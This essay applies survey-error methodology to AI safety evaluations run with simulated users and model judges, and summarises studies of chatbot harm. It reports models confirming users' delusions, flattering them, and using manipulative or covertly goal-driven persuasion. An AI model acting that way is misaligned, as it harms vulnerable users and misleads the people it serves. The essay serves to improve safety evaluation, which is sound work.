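# Error sources when simulated users stand in for humans in AI safety evaluations

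## What simulated users do in a safety evaluation, and how survey research classifies error

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how easily, an AI system does something harmful. When the system is a chatbot, the result depends partly on what users ask for, how they phrase it, and whether they push back when the first answer disappoints them. An evaluator therefore needs users, and in many evaluations the users are language models, the same kind of program as the chatbot being tested.

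A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to write the user's side of a conversation with the tested model, the AI system whose safety is being evaluated. A judge, which may be a third model, a fixed rule or a person, then labels the conversation, for example as harmful or not. A simulated user whose job is to provoke harmful behaviour, as an attacker would, is a simulated red-teamer.

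The result is usually a percentage, which people want to read as a fact about real users. Survey researchers make a similar inference when they question a few thousand people, record the answers imperfectly and then make a claim about a whole country. Since the 1940s they have been cataloguing the errors that arise in this process. Most of that catalogue also applies to simulated users, though some of it has to be adapted.

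### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful replies to adults who ask about their health. This example and all its numbers are invented. The evaluator starts with two lists. One contains personas, which are descriptions of people for the simulated user to play, such as a 34-year-old night-shift nurse who sleeps badly, types in short bursts and distrusts her doctor. The other contains scenarios, which each describe a situation and a goal. For example, the nurse's sleeping pills have stopped working and she wants to know whether she can double the dose. Together the lists form what survey researchers call the frame, the list from which they draw the units to study.

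An evaluator can copy personas from the profiles of real survey respondents, write them by hand or have a language model invent them. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) review what model-written survey answers can and cannot support. They point out that invented profiles need to be checked both for whether the mix of people is right and for whether each one answers as such a person would.

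To start each conversation, the evaluator's software gives the simulated user one persona, one scenario and some standing instructions (stay in character, write one message at a time, stop once your goal is met). The simulated user writes an opening message. The software passes this message to the tested model, without the persona, and returns the reply to the simulated user. The two models alternate until the simulated user ends the conversation or it reaches a length limit. In the illustrative example, 50 personas have 20 conversations each, producing 1,000 transcripts.

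The judge labels each conversation using a rubric, a written description of what counts as harmful. The rubric might list encouraging a dangerous dose or talking someone out of seeking urgent care. A script then counts the labels. Here the judge finds a harmful reply in 40 of the 1,000 conversations, and the evaluator reports a rate of 4%.

That 4% is the share of conversations between this tested model and this simulated user, over these personas and scenarios, that this judge labeled "harmful". The developer wanted the rate for the target population, which is the real users and conversations it wants to make a claim about. Statisticians call the exact quantity a researcher sets out to estimate the estimand. An evaluator who never writes down the estimand will find it hard to say later whether 4% was close to it.

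### Why evaluators simulate

Evaluators use simulated users partly to save money and time. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, slides on AI in survey production, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and lists participant recruitment, pretesting and repeated redesign among the burdens. A long conversation with a chatbot is more demanding for a participant than a questionnaire, and a developer who changes its model every few weeks would have to recruit again for each version.

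Simulation may not save much money, because online panels of real people remain fairly cheap, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. They also suspect that models are worst at imitating the populations that cost the most to reach, in which case simulation would save the most money where its results are least reliable.

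Simulated users also make evaluations easier to repeat. An evaluator can test last month's model and this month's from the same 1,000 starting points, whereas a person who has talked to the old version brings that experience to the new one. The comparison only works if the simulated user and the judge also stay the same. Rothschild and colleagues warn that providers update models without notice, and that identical prompts can yield different results from one run to the next even when the procedure hasn't changed.

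The last reason for using simulated users is ethical, and for some topics it may be decisive. To observe how a chatbot treats suicidal people, an evaluator would have to recruit suicidal people and expose them to possibly harmful replies from a system not yet known to be safe. Using simulated users avoids this. However, the simulation can only be checked against human data, which will be scarcest for these same topics.

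### Total survey error

In sampling theory, a sample gives an unbiased estimate of a population value if the researcher has a complete list of the population, draws people from it with known probabilities, reaches all of them and records their answers correctly. Fieldwork never meets all these conditions. According to *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010), the framework of that name arose early in the history of sample surveys as a tool for thinking about the gaps between ideal and practical conditions. The survey methodologist Tom W. Smith cites Judith Lessler's 1984 definition of total survey error as the difference between the true value for the full target population and the value the survey estimates.

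Salganik, in *The total survey error framework*, traces the framework to the 1940s and draws two ideas from it. One is that errors can come from measurement or from representation. Suppose a researcher surveys some adults in France about online privacy. Inferring what the respondents think from their answers is a problem of measurement. Inferring what all French adults think from what the respondents think is a problem of representation. Asking bad questions or asking the wrong people is enough to produce a bad estimate. In the chatbot example, representation covers which personas and scenarios are on the lists and which of them yield a usable transcript. Measurement covers what happens in the conversation and how the judge interprets it.

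Salganik's other idea is the difference between bias and variance. Imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The estimates will scatter, and the variance is the size of that scatter. Their average may also sit away from the truth, and that distance is the bias. Survey statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

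The formula follows from splitting each estimate's error into its distance from the average estimate and the distance of that average from the truth. Squaring the sum produces a cross-term, but the first part averages out to zero over many repetitions and takes the cross-term with it. For the mean of M independent model-generated responses, Hou and Wang write the result as

mean squared error = σ²/M + (μ − θ)²

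where σ² is the variance of a single generated response, μ is the mean that the generating procedure would reach if it ran for ever, and θ is the true human value. The number of responses, M, appears in the first term only. More responses bring the estimate closer to μ, and they have no effect at all on how far μ lies from θ.

For example, suppose the true rate of harmful replies among real users were 7%, so that the simulation's 4% reflected a bias of three percentage points. If the 1,000 conversations were independent (a generous assumption, since they share 50 personas), the standard error would be about 0.6 points and the root mean squared error 3.06 points. Running 10,000 conversations instead would cut the standard error to 0.2 points but lower the root mean squared error by only about 0.05 points, to 3.01.

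Meanwhile, the published result looks more precise, because the usual 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 2.8–5.2% to 3.6–4.4%, though neither interval contains 7%. Hou and Wang calculated the effect for a human proportion of 45% and a model that generates 50%. The nominal 95% interval contains the human value 81.4% of the time with 100 generated answers, but only 10.9% of the time with 1,000. The largest studies will therefore most mislead readers who take a narrow interval as a sign of quality.

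Salganik stresses that a procedure with a small bias and a small variance can still give estimates closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a large variance. With the same illustrative figures, an unbiased study of 50 real users, with one conversation each, would have a typical error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.06 for the simulation. A study of 100 would have a typical error of about 2.6 points, and the two methods would be equally accurate at around 70 people. This comparison requires assuming a value for the bias, because the bias cannot be estimated from the simulation alone.

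Representation and measurement errors can also hide each other. Hou and Wang split the bias of a generated average into a part that comes from who is in the simulation and a part that comes from how they respond. With p for each group's share of the population, q for its share of the simulation, and separate human and generated averages within each group, the two parts are:

composition part = sum over groups of (q − p) × generated average

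response part = sum over groups of p × (generated average − human average)

In their worked example, two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second give a certain answer, so the true figure is 50%. The simulation makes the first group 70% of the total and the second 30%, and the simulated members give that answer 40% and 80% of the time. The simulated total is 52%, only 2 points too high, because a composition error of −8 points offsets most of a response error of +10. Correcting only the group shares would move the estimate to 60%, which is 10 points too high. A simulated harm rate could match a human one for the same reason, so a match alone is not enough to trust either the personas or the conversations.

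Developers often care less about the rate itself than about whether a new version of the model is safer than the old one. The error in the difference between two rates is the difference between their biases, so if the simulated user distorts both versions' results by the same amount, the distortion cancels out. But the two distortions may differ. Hou and Wang give an example in which two groups have true values of 30% and 70%, and the model estimates both at 50%. The overall average is correct, but the estimates miss the 40-point gap between the groups. The same could happen with two versions of a chatbot if, for example, the new one differs from the old mainly in how it handles long, angry conversations that the simulated user never has.

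### Matching the survey to the evaluation

Survey researchers further divide errors of representation and measurement by the stage at which they enter. Nearly every stage has a counterpart in a simulated evaluation. Nonresponse has one too, because simulated answers can go missing. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared simulated answers with European survey data, and 8,911 of its 9,000 scheduled answers were valid. Of the other 89, 70 were malformed, 12 were lost to technical failures, five skipped the question and two gave impossible values; none was a refusal. The loss was only 1 per cent but uneven, as all four cells with low counts of valid answers came from the same model, DeepSeek, in the older age group and under the same framing.

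| Survey stage | Counterpart in the evaluation | Category of error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the concept and the population | Define harm and say whose conversations the claim concerns | Specification error: a gap between the concept of interest and what the researcher actually measures | The developer wants to know about injured users; the rubric counts alarming sentences |
| Draw up the frame | List the personas and scenarios | Coverage error: the frame leaves out people or behaviours, or includes some that do not occur | No persona writes in a second language |
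| Draw the sample | Pick personas and set the number of conversations | Sampling error: the researcher observes only some of the units in the frame | Another 50 personas from the same list would have given 3% |
| Reach the people selected | Run each conversation to its end | Nonresponse: selected units yield no usable data | The simulated user refuses to play a suicidal person, and those conversations drop out |
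| Ask and answer | Let the simulated user and the tested model exchange messages | Measurement error: the conversation differs from the one a real user in that situation would have had | The simulated user explains its whole problem at once, where a person would hint at it |
| Code the answers | Parse and judge the transcripts | Processing error: mistakes that enter after the conversation | The judge labels a refusal harmful because it repeats the user's words |
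| Weight and estimate | Combine the labels into a rate | Processing error | Every persona counts equally, though some kinds of user are far more common |

Groves and Lyberg concede that the studies needed to estimate the separate components are burdensome and that most surveys never carry them out, so evaluators should not expect to fill in a number for every row. They see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, when a researcher can still reallocate money. The evaluator in the example could use it to decide whether to spend the next thousand dollars on more conversations, more personas or a person to check the judge's labels.

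The analogy fits poorly in the fifth row. In a survey, the interviewer asks questions and the researcher studies the respondent's answers. A simulated user does part of both jobs. It stands in for a sampled person, as a respondent does, but its messages also elicit the behaviour under study, as an interviewer's questions do. One flaw can therefore count as two kinds of error. If the simulated user is always polite, rude people are missing from the simulated population, which is a coverage error. The politeness also changes the replies in conversations whose persona should have been curt, which is a measurement error.

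Simulated users also act as interviewers, a role that deserves more attention than it usually gets. For AI systems that interview real people, Rothschild and colleagues recommend treating each distinct configuration of a model as one interviewer and measuring how similar the answers it collects are to one another. In the illustrative example, one model plays all 50 personas, so by this definition one interviewer conducted all 1,000 interviews. More conversations with that model would not average out its quirks, but running a second model on the same personas and scenarios would give some idea of how large they are.

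The comparison with survey research is also imperfect because the two measure different things. A survey tries to measure something a respondent already has, such as an age, a vote or an opinion. A safety evaluation measures the tested model's behaviour, and the "true value" is the hypothetical rate at which the model would have replied harmfully if a real person had been typing. One advantage of the safety evaluation is that the model's half of each transcript is real. The replies come from the system the public will use, or one very close to it, whereas a survey of simulated respondents contains no words from the people it is about.

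### Adaptations for language models

Researchers often extend the total survey error framework to new kinds of data. For example, Yuli Patrick Hsieh and Joe Murphy's chapter "Total Twitter Error", in *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017), sorts the errors in measuring opinion from tweets into coverage, query and interpretation error.

The closest relative of a simulated-user evaluation is total simulated survey error (TS2E), a framework for simulated survey respondents by Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026). *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises TS2E as following a simulated survey through its life cycle and attributing error to the design decisions at each stage. Sen and colleagues tested it on vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Of the design choices they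 examined, the one with the strongest and most consistent effect on performance was whether the persona included political attitudes such as party identification and ideology.

That finding should be applied to safety evaluations with care. Party identification strongly predicts a vote, and Hou and Wang remark that supplying it changes the task if the intended application would start from demographics alone. It is much less obvious which fact about a person would be as predictive in a conversation about sleeping pills. A fuller persona does not necessarily make a simulated user more lifelike either, since Suchecki and Florès found that a persona determines a model's answers far more strongly than it determines a real person's. A safety evaluation also has a step that a simulated questionnaire lacks. The answer that TS2E traces back to its sources would be only a message to a second model,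 whose reply is the outcome.

The AAPOR task force uses total survey error as the framework for its whole report but strictly limits where it applies. Rothschild and colleagues separate three uses of AI-generated survey answers. Researchers can test a questionnaire on a model before people see it, fill gaps in human data, or replace human respondents entirely. Filling gaps might reduce coverage and nonresponse error while adding processing error. The task force places full replacement "basically outside the bounds of total survey error" because the framework starts from the human respondent. It prefers to speak of synthetic responses rather than synthetic samples because prompting a model is not a sampling design.

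A simulated-user evaluation has no human respondents either, so the objection, read literally, would exclude it too. The objection is somewhat weaker here, because a safety evaluator wants to know what a chatbot does and can observe that, though only in response to input that no person wrote, whereas a pollster wants to know what people think and can't observe that in a model's output. The estimand still refers to real users, so Lessler's subtraction remains meaningful. But the task force is right about sampling. When a pollster draws real people with known probabilities, sampling theory connects the sample to the public. No such theory connects 50 invented personas to any population, so the connection has to come from evidence about how people behave.

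Rothschild and colleagues also don't give AI errors a separate category. They say any AI tool used in a survey should address the intended task (validity), do it well (performance), give similar results when prompts or models change slightly (sensitivity) and give consistent results when nothing changes (reliability). How a performance error is classified in the survey scheme depends on the tool's task. For example, a model that sorts open-ended answers into categories makes processing errors, while one that writes the code for the final data file makes analytic errors. By the same logic, if one language model plays both the user and the judge, its mistakes are measurement error in the first role and processing error in the second, and an evaluator would look for them in different places.

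The task force's bluntest warning is about quality control that is "LLMs all the way down", where the same class of systems produces the material and is the main judge of its quality. It cites evidence that language models favour text written by language models. An evaluation with a simulated user and a model as judge has this structure, since models produce the questions, the answers and the grades. The task force accepts model graders for well-defined tasks with clear right answers, provided that people supervise them and check their labels statistically against human ones. It wants stronger human oversight for deciding whether the exercise addresses the intended task in the first place.

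## The gap between a harmful reply and a harmed person

Specification error is a mismatch between what an evaluation measures and what the developer is worried about. In the illustrative evaluation, the developer is worried about people taking dangerous doses or putting off urgent care. Even if the 50 personas matched real users, the simulated user wrote exactly as they do, and the judge labelled every transcript correctly, the 4% would only be the true share of conversations containing a harmful reply.

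*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring what appears in AI-generated answers, separates the estimand, which needs a stated unit and denominator, from three things that researchers easily confuse with it. The construct is the phenomenon of interest, which in the example is harm to people who ask about their health. The operationalisation turns the construct into observable situations and criteria, in the example the personas, scenarios and rubric. The estimator is the calculation, in the example 40 divided by 1,000. Specification error arises in the step from construct to operationalisation, before anyone runs a conversation.

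Repeating the measurement will not reveal this error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a method for splitting the variance of safety scores among prompts, test items and judges, but does not address whether the scores measure the right construct, because that requires outside data. A partial check takes less work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of AI benchmarks, recommends examining whether failures correlate with something other than the intended construct. The evaluator in the example might find that most of the 40 flagged replies share alarming vocabulary, and that a pharmacist would consider half of them good advice.

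### From reply to outcome

A harmful reply doesn't always harm the user. If the chatbot tells the night-shift nurse that she can double her dose, she is injured only if she believes it, takes the pills and reacts badly to them. She may instead check the leaflet, or take two pills and merely oversleep.

The same rate of harmful replies can lead to different numbers of injuries. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 1,000 real conversations contain a harmful reply, and the evaluation gives the correct rate of 4%. If half of those 40 users believe the reply, half of the believers act on it, and one in 20 of those who act is injured, there are 0.5 injuries per 1,000 conversations. If 90% believe it, 75% of those act on it, and one in five of those who act is injured, there are 5.4.

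Some harm also occurs without all the usual steps between a reply and its effect on a person. A cruel reply can hurt as soon as someone reads it, and months of pleasant conversations might crowd out sleep or friends even if each one is harmless by any rubric.

A simulated user provides no direct evidence of what happens after the reply. It can write that it will take two pills tonight, but nobody takes them. Some studies nevertheless report simulated outcomes. In *EmoAgent* (2025), simulated patients completed psychological tests before and after talking to character chatbots, and delusion scores worsened for more than 90% of them on average in both conversation styles tested. Those scores come from a language model filling in a questionnaire in character. They may be a useful sign of a worrying conversation, but they are not evidence of how often real patients get worse.

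Logs of real conversations can show more of the steps between a harmful reply and a harmed person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports users who adopted distorted beliefs that an AI had validated, then filed documents, ended relationships or moved home. However, the method detects such cases only when users tell the chatbot about them, and most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to report a problem. Logs also don't show what the same people would have done without the chatbot.

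### Four kinds of claim

How much the missing links matter depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The examples in the table are invented.

| Claim | Estimand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: a failure can occur | Whether at least one conversation that a real user could plausibly have produces a harmful reply | The chatbot can tell someone to double a dose of sleeping pills |
| Comparison: one model fails more often than another | The difference between two models' rates of harmful replies over the same stated set of users and situations | The new version fails in 2% of these conversations and the old one in 4% |
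| Prevalence: failures occur at a given rate among real users | The share of the target population's conversations, or of its users, with a harmful reply in a stated period | In March, 4% of health conversations contained a harmful reply |
| Causation: use of the model causes a given harm | The difference between users' outcomes with the model and the outcomes the same users would have had without it, or with another version | The chatbot causes three extra overdoses a year per 100,000 users |

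A single transcript can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a harmful reply, provided the reply really is harmful and a person might have written the user's messages. The persona need not be typical. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) takes this approach, describing its simulated users as approximations for stress-testing chatbots, not as calibrated copies of real patients. It is much harder to show that a failure can't occur. Even if 1,000 independent conversations contained no harmful reply, the true rate in that simulated population could still be about 0.3%.

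To compare two models, the evaluator must also run both against the same simulated users and situations. The result applies directly to the simulated population, but it extends to real users only if the distortions in the two models' rates roughly cancel or the difference between the rates is too large for the distortions to explain.

A prevalence claim requires knowing how common each kind of conversation is in real use, and simulated transcripts don't contain that information. If one persona in ten represents someone in crisis, crisis conversations make up a tenth of the simulated total, whether the true share is a tenth or a thousandth.

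Nobody can directly observe a chatbot's effect on a person, because no one lives through the same month both with and without it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to use the chatbot or go without it, then compare the groups. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model breaks the rubric can't replace this experiment, because a model that never breaks the rubric could still do harm, and users could ignore the bad replies of one that often does.

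### *Lost in Delusion*

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to people whose distress is connected to a delusion. The study drew on 40 published sources, including news stories, court filings and clinical case reports, about people who had developed or deepened delusional beliefs while using chatbots. A language model recombined patterns from these cases into 30 personas, and a co-author with doctoral training in clinical psychology reviewed them. Ten personas have a delusional attachment to the chatbot, 11 believe it is conscious or godlike, and nine believe they have a divine mission. One persona is a 22-year-old barista who has stopped eating real meals after a breakup. In the delusional version, she believes she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally.

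The other version of the barista is equally distressed but has no delusion. Every persona comes in such a pair, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the delusion. Each conversation lasts 16 turns and moves on a fixed schedule from small talk through mild and moderate distress to hints of self-harm, suicide or violence in the last four turns. The researchers produced 4,200 conversations using three schedules, six tested models and eight ways of prompting them. A judge model scored every reply on how far it confirmed the delusion, how far it enabled harm, whether it directed the user to professional or social support, and four aspects of empathy. The judge's safety labels agreed well with human ones.

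With ordinary prompting, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53–61%. In the conversations without delusions, every model stayed below 6%. The delusion also reduced offers of help. OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, directed the user to support in 37.2% of crisis turns when the user was only distressed, but in 8.3% when the user was also deluded.

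The models had detected the distress. When the researchers had them rate it before replying, they rated it "moderate" in at least 93% of crisis turns without a delusion and at least 88% of those with one. Aquilina and colleagues call this a recognition–intervention gap.

The study easily supports the claim that the weaker models can give harmful replies. Its comparison between the two groups of models is also strong, because the simulated user would have to distort their results in very different ways to produce a gap between 5% and 53% by itself. The study doesn't show how common the problem is among real users. All 40 sources describe something going wrong, and they don't indicate how many chatbot users resemble these people, so the 61% is not the rate at which any real group of users has its delusions confirmed.

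The study also cannot show that the replies made anyone worse, because its instructions script the simulated user's decline in advance. The deluded simulated user is instructed to respond to validation with excitement, fascination or "deepening conviction" and never to correct what the chatbot says about itself. The user's distress rises on schedule whatever the chatbot does, so a chatbot that handled the first 12 turns perfectly would still face a crisis in the 13th. This is a sensible way to study replies, since every model has to deal with a similar crisis. But Aquilina and colleagues write that their measures "capture observable response behaviour, not downstream clinical outcomes", and finding out whether such replies worsen psychosis would take a prospective study with clinical oversight.

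### What happened to people in trials

Several recent trials have measured people directly, although none enrolled people in a psychotic crisis. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice.

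Despite this influence, the two groups' well-being did not differ at follow-up. Around 6–8% of participants had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, but the proportion was about the same in every group, including the people who had chatted about hobbies. Without a control group, readers could easily have blamed the advice for their deterioration.

The trial also shows why an estimand must specify its denominator. GPT-4o wrote potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of its messages, but 22 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one such message. The researchers' software intercepted these messages and had the model write new ones. This was the ethical choice, but it means the trial measured the effect of advice that was almost entirely safe. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate what the 40 harmful replies in the example would do to anyone.

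Researchers can avoid this problem by varying a less dangerous property of the replies. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and a separate test with 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had only one conversation.

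People became most attached to the moderately warm version of the model and less attached to the warmest one, although the model's relationship-seeking behaviour rose more steadily. A rubric that counted relationship-seeking remarks would therefore have ranked these two versions in the wrong order for attachment. After four weeks, relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding ones.

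Kirk and colleagues found a possible sign of dependency, in which people came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This figure, the number needed to harm, is one divided by the difference in risk, which here is about 4.3 percentage points. It is a proper causal estimate, with a stated exposure, comparison and outcome. However, the outcome is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis, and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided).

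*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Automated classifiers found empathy in 47% of text replies, 43% of engaging-voice replies and 29% of neutral-voice replies. Text replies also ignored users' boundaries least often. But at equal daily use, people who typed ended up slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent than people who used either voice.

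I would not draw strong conclusions from that reversal alone, because the loneliness differences were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale and the advantage of voice faded with longer use.

Adjusting for daily use also complicates the comparison, because people talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the small overall fall in loneliness.

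Two other trials did include a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The trial had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 new university students used a supportive chatbot, texted another student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely.

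Observational results look worse for chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 answered the follow-up survey, and people whose lives are going badly may turn to companions more. The trials avoid the second problem, but they are short and small. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of 183 people would probably include nobody who was seriously harmed.

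### Manipulation and flattery

Research on manipulation tests reply scores more directly, because researchers can count a model's tactics and measure their effects in the same conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' minds about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read information cards instead.

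Akbulut and colleagues scored the tactics only in the policy conversations, where manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the explicit instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered to donate money. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and maligning other groups with more. The explicit instruction did affect some beliefs about investments and supplements, so the tactics are not always irrelevant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people, in which a model with a simple manipulative aim swayed them as effectively as one using established psychological strategies.

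Reply scores matched harm to people more closely for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic model left people 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

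Here the researchers changed the replies and people's judgements changed with them, which is good evidence that replies affect beliefs. The evidence that they affect actions is weaker, because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a single reply and imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. The effects were two to three times as large, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, so even real people may give misleading answers when they stand in for the person with the problem.

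### The case for scoring replies

Developers still have good reasons to score replies. They can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions, but they can't control whether a user lives alone. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour is what an evaluator can reliably capture before release, and that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

Researchers can also score replies quickly enough to test fixes. Aquilina and colleagues found that the weaker models confirmed delusions less when they had to check for delusional beliefs and then draft guidance on how to respond, but not when they had to assess the user's distress. Testing eight sets of instructions on people with psychosis would be slow and indefensible.

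For some conversations, professionals already have standards for a good reply. Guidance on psychosis recommends acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the delusion. Clinicians wrote and reviewed the starting scenarios for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots' conversations with adolescents about mental health, and helped refine its safety criteria over 11 rounds of discussion and scoring. A therapist who assured a patient that a delusion was true would be at fault even if the patient later recovered, and it seems reasonable to hold a chatbot to the same standard.

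This is a sound defence of claims about how a model behaves. An evaluator doesn't need to find an injured patient to report that a model broke a clinical standard in half of its replies. But a standard that separates good replies from bad ones doesn't show that twice as many bad replies do twice as much harm. In the trials, more sycophancy shifted people's judgements, more warmth increased attachment only up to a point, and more manipulation often made no detectable difference. An evaluator can't assume which of these patterns applies to advice about sleeping pills.

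The distinction can also matter legally. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Counting manipulative replies therefore addresses only part of the legal test.

Reply scores are least helpful when a change that improves them might make users less safe. Suppose the developer in the example could cut harmful replies from 4% to 2% by making the chatbot refuse far more health questions. Some of the people it turned away would call a pharmacist, and others would double the dose without asking anyone. The effect on users' safety would depend on how many did each, and the developer could learn that only by following real users after the refusal.

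## Coverage error: people and behaviours missing from the simulated population

Even a perfect rubric gives the wrong rate if the evaluator applies it to the wrong conversations. In the illustrative evaluation, every conversation starts from a persona and scenario the evaluator listed beforehand. If nobody on the list drinks heavily, none of the 1,000 transcripts will show what the chatbot tells someone who has finished a bottle of wine and wants to take a sleeping pill.

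Coverage error arises when these lists, the frame, don't match the target population. The University of Michigan's survey glossary entry *Coverage error* lists several causes. The most familiar is undercoverage, where some members of the population are missing from the frame. A frame can also include units from outside the population, such as a patient who recites dosing guidelines from memory, which no real user would do. It can also list the same unit more than once. For example, two personas with different names and jobs who ask the same questions in the same way give that kind of user double weight. Survey researchers often call both of the last two problems overcoverage, although the Michigan glossary uses the word only for duplicates.

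### How an omission becomes a bias

The true rate of harmful replies is an average of the rate among people the frame covers and the rate among people it leaves out, weighted by the size of each group. Subtracting that average from the covered group's rate gives the bias:

coverage bias = share left out × (rate among covered − rate among left out)

Suppose the sampling frame covers 80% of real health conversations, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 4% of the covered conversations and 9% of the rest. The true rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. The evaluation's estimate is 4%, so the bias is 0.2 × (4 − 9) = −1 percentage point.

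Because the formula multiplies two quantities, a large omission causes no bias if the missing people get harmful replies at the same rate as everyone else. Even a small omission can matter a great deal if the rates differ widely. If the frame left out only 1% of conversations and the chatbot failed in half of them, the bias would be just under half a percentage point, but about one in nine harmful replies would go to people the evaluation never simulated.

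As Weisstein, in *Undercoverage*, notes, a larger sample from the same frame leaves the omission in place.

Overcoverage can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose 10 of the 50 personas match none of the chatbot's real users, and the chatbot fails in 12% of their conversations but only 2% of the rest. The estimated failure rate is still 4%, but the true rate is 2%.

Survey researchers have occasionally measured both parts of the formula. *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2013) examined an American survey on fertility and family life. The survey's staff build part of the frame by walking or driving around an area and listing every home they see. The researchers sent a second person to list homes in areas where the survey had already interviewed residents. The second list omitted 13.6% of the homes already known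 to exist, and small apartment buildings and mobile homes were especially easy to overlook.

The survey already had answers from some of the overlooked homes, so Eckman and Kreuter could calculate how leaving them out would have changed its estimates. The estimated share of people with very low incomes would have been about 12% too high in relative terms, and the share with a university degree about 6% too low. The average number of sexual partners would have barely changed. Of 30 estimates, eight or nine had a statistically significant bias, depending on the method. A frame that is good enough for one question can therefore be poor for another, so an evaluator who has checked a set of personas for medication advice can't assume that the same set works for testing emotional dependence.

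An evaluator usually doesn't know what share of people the simulated population leaves out, or the rate among them. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives a coverage rate of 76.2% for Americans living in group quarters, such as college dormitories, in 2006. The bureau could calculate this because it had independent estimates of the population. No comparable estimate exists for people who ask chatbots about sleeping pills, although a developer with access to its logs could attempt one.

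Knowing only the share of conversations that the frame misses doesn't narrow down the true rate much. If the evaluator in the example knew that this share was 20% but knew nothing about the missing conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.2%, if none of them contained a harmful reply, to 23.2%, if all of them did.

### Longer lists of personas

Adding more personas does not necessarily fix coverage error. The bank in *PersonaFactory* (2026) contains 743,010 personas from 177 countries, with gender balanced by design and quotas for countries. The simulated people are still younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population, and students and technology workers are overrepresented. The bank therefore probably underrepresents the people most likely to misunderstand a dosing instruction.

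Another approach is to aim for variety instead of matching the population's proportions. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish density matching, where the goal is to include each kind of person as often as they occur, from support coverage, where the goal is to include every kind at least once. They prefer support coverage for stress tests, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the worst failures and density matching gives them almost no weight. If one user in 1,000 is in a manic episode, a set of 50 personas that matches the population's proportions will probably contain nobody who is.

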